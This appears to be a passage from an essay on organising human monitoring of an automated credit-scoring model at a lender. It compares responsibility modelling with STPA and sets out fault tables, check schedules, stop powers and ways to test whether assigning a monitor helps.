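In Sommerville and his colleagues' responsibility modelling, an analyst first draws a diagram that links each duty to the person, organisation or software that holds it and to whatever that holder needs to carry it out. The analyst then asks what would happen if the holder performed the duty late, badly or not at all.

For the lender, one duty would be to compare scores with repayments. This requires both sets of records, an afternoon a month, and access to someone who can suspend the model. The diagram would show no holder for this duty. It would show the compliance officer as the holder of a second duty, signing off the model each quarter, but no link between that officer and the scores. The method is well suited to finding duties that lack a holder or the resources to carry them out.

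Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the harm. The analyst first states which losses matter and which conditions could lead to them, such as approving people who cannot repay. The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could cause harm. One command at the lender is to suspend automatic approvals:

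| How the command can go wrong | What would happen at the lender |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The model drifts and automatic approvals continue |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The model is healthy, and loan officers face a needless backlog |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The lender suspends the model in March, after fourteen months of bad loans |
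| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The lender restarts the model before anyone has found the cause |

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why each of these might happen. The command might come too late because the repayment records never reach the person who can suspend the model, or because that person wrongly believes the provider is checking. STPA is therefore better than a diagram of duties at finding missing information and bad timing.

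Neither method would necessarily have prevented the explosion at Buncefield. A diagram of duties would have shown, correctly, that Motherwell tested the independent switch, and the analyst might have been satisfied. STPA would have led the analyst to a better question, how the depot would know that the switch could still operate after a test. But somebody would still have had to ask TAV, the switch's maker.

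Both methods also depend on an accurate account of how people work. In Sommerville's hospital, an analyst who relied on written procedures would have missed the most reliable check, which was the bed manager's walks round the wards.

### The lender's system, fault by fault

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a month and the model approves half of them. Before the lender assigns anyone to monitor the model, an analysis of six kinds of fault might look like this:

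| Fault | Signal | Who can see it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scores stop predicting repayment | Missed payments, within about six months | Data team | Nobody has to look |
| The model rejects people who would repay | None | Nobody | Nobody has to create a signal |
| Some of the data arrive blank | Number of blanks each day | Data team | Nobody counts them |
| The provider changes the model | An update notice, or a new score for an old application | Provider; the lender only if it tests | The contract doesn't require notice |
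| The model makes more errors for one group of people | Error rates by group | Nobody, without data on group membership | Nobody has to decide whether to collect the data |
| Loan officers approve recommendations unread | Deliberate errors that they fail to catch | Nobody | Nobody tests the officers |

The data team could detect only two of the six faults from the records it already has. Appointing someone to monitor the other four would achieve little unless the lender also arranged a signal that would reveal them.

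The lender could make a senior analyst in the data team the owner of the model, with a named deputy. The analyst could suspend automatic approvals the same day, and loan officers would decide applications by hand until the head of lending agreed to a restart. This makes stopping the model easier than restarting it, which is sensible because anyone who wants to stop a profitable system is likely to face pressure to leave it running.

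| Fault | Who must check, and how often | Who can stop the system | Who checks the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scores stop predicting repayment | Model owner, monthly | Model owner | Finance department repeats one month's comparison each quarter |
| The model rejects people who would repay | Model owner, quarterly | Model owner | Finance department confirms that the lender made the test loans |
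| Some of the data arrive blank | Engineer on duty, daily, with an automatic count | Engineer on duty | Model owner sends a blank test file each month |
| The provider changes the model | Model owner, weekly | Model owner | Compliance officer compares the provider's list of updates with the owner's records each quarter |
| The model makes more errors for one group | Compliance officer, twice a year | Compliance officer | Outside auditor, yearly |
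| Loan officers approve recommendations unread | Lending supervisor, monthly | Lending supervisor, by holding payments | Compliance officer reviews the test files each quarter |

The lender now needs to give the compliance officer access to the scores, some training, and time away from other work. Without these, the lender would repeat the original mistake in the new table.

For the first fault, the owner needs to know which result should prompt her to investigate. In August, for example, she would look at the loans from January, because those borrowers have had about six months to miss a payment. Suppose 4% normally do, or 40 out of 1,000. If she investigates whenever 55 or more do, chance will cause a false alarm about once in 80 months. If the true rate has risen to 7%, she has about a 98% chance of noticing it in the first month's figures.

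The loans from February to July have already gone out by then, so the lender also needs an earlier signal. The provider could state the range of interest rates that the model's original records covered. If the owner had been required to review the model whenever rates left that range, she would have begun in January. She could then have tightened the approval rules while she waited for repayments, although the review would not have proved that the model was wrong. The EDPS similarly recommends that systems check whether the conditions for reliable operation still hold.

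To find out whether the model wrongly rejects people, the lender could choose 20 rejected applicants at random each month and lend each $2,000. Of the 240 loans made in a year, about 60 would default if a quarter of borrowers failed to repay, and about 14 if only 6% did, a difference too large to put down to chance. Even if those 60 borrowers repaid nothing, the lost principal would be about $120,000. But a loan that someone can't afford harms the borrower too, so the lender should exclude people whose income plainly can't cover the repayments, which means the results won't apply to them.

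The owner can detect changes to the model by running the same 200 old applications through it every week. A credit model of this kind should give the same application the same score each time, so a different score means something has changed. The contract should also require the provider to announce updates in advance and the lender to send back monthly repayment totals.

The check for unequal errors raises a legal problem, because the lender may not know its applicants' ethnicity or religion. Under the amended AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The provision permits this work but does not require it, so the lender has to decide whether to assign it to someone.

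The table still has no row for security, one of Rao and colleagues' six categories. Somebody might discover which forged payslips the model accepts and sell the method to others. The lender could have a fraud investigator phone the employers of 30 approved applicants each month, and give the investigator the power to hold suspicious payments. The head of lending could check this work by occasionally adding a forged file.

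Someone also has to check the last checker on the list, and the lender can avoid an endless chain of checkers by requiring regular reports. For example, the model owner might have to send the head of lending a report on the fifth of every month, even when nothing is wrong. If the report doesn't arrive, the head of lending knows by the sixth that monitoring has stopped. A report can still be careless, so the finance department repeats some of the calculations.

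### Evidence that assigning the duty helps

Very little direct evidence shows that tables like these reduce failures. Cymek's results on individual feedback support assigning each check to a named person and reviewing that person's results. But her experiments did not compare an assigned duty with no duty at all, the comparison most relevant to a model that nobody is monitoring.

Neither the cockpit observations nor the hospital survey fills this gap, since neither compared failures with and without an assigned monitor. Rao and colleagues conclude that validated methods for monitoring AI after launch are still at an early stage. A company that uses responsibility modelling or STPA may find many gaps on paper, but their number does not show how many failures it has avoided.

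Counting failures before and after an assignment could also mislead. If the lender appoints a model owner, she will probably find faults that nobody had noticed, so recorded failures may rise even as monitoring improves. The time between the start of a fault and its discovery is a better measure.

A large company could test whether appointing owners for automated systems gets faults reported sooner. It could take 60 systems, appoint owners for 30 chosen at random, and leave the others as they are. It would then plant the same harmless faults in all 60, such as a batch of blank test records, and count the days until somebody reported them. The company would have to keep the timing secret and give the owners no extra staff or better alarms. Otherwise, it could not tell whether any improvement came from the assignment.
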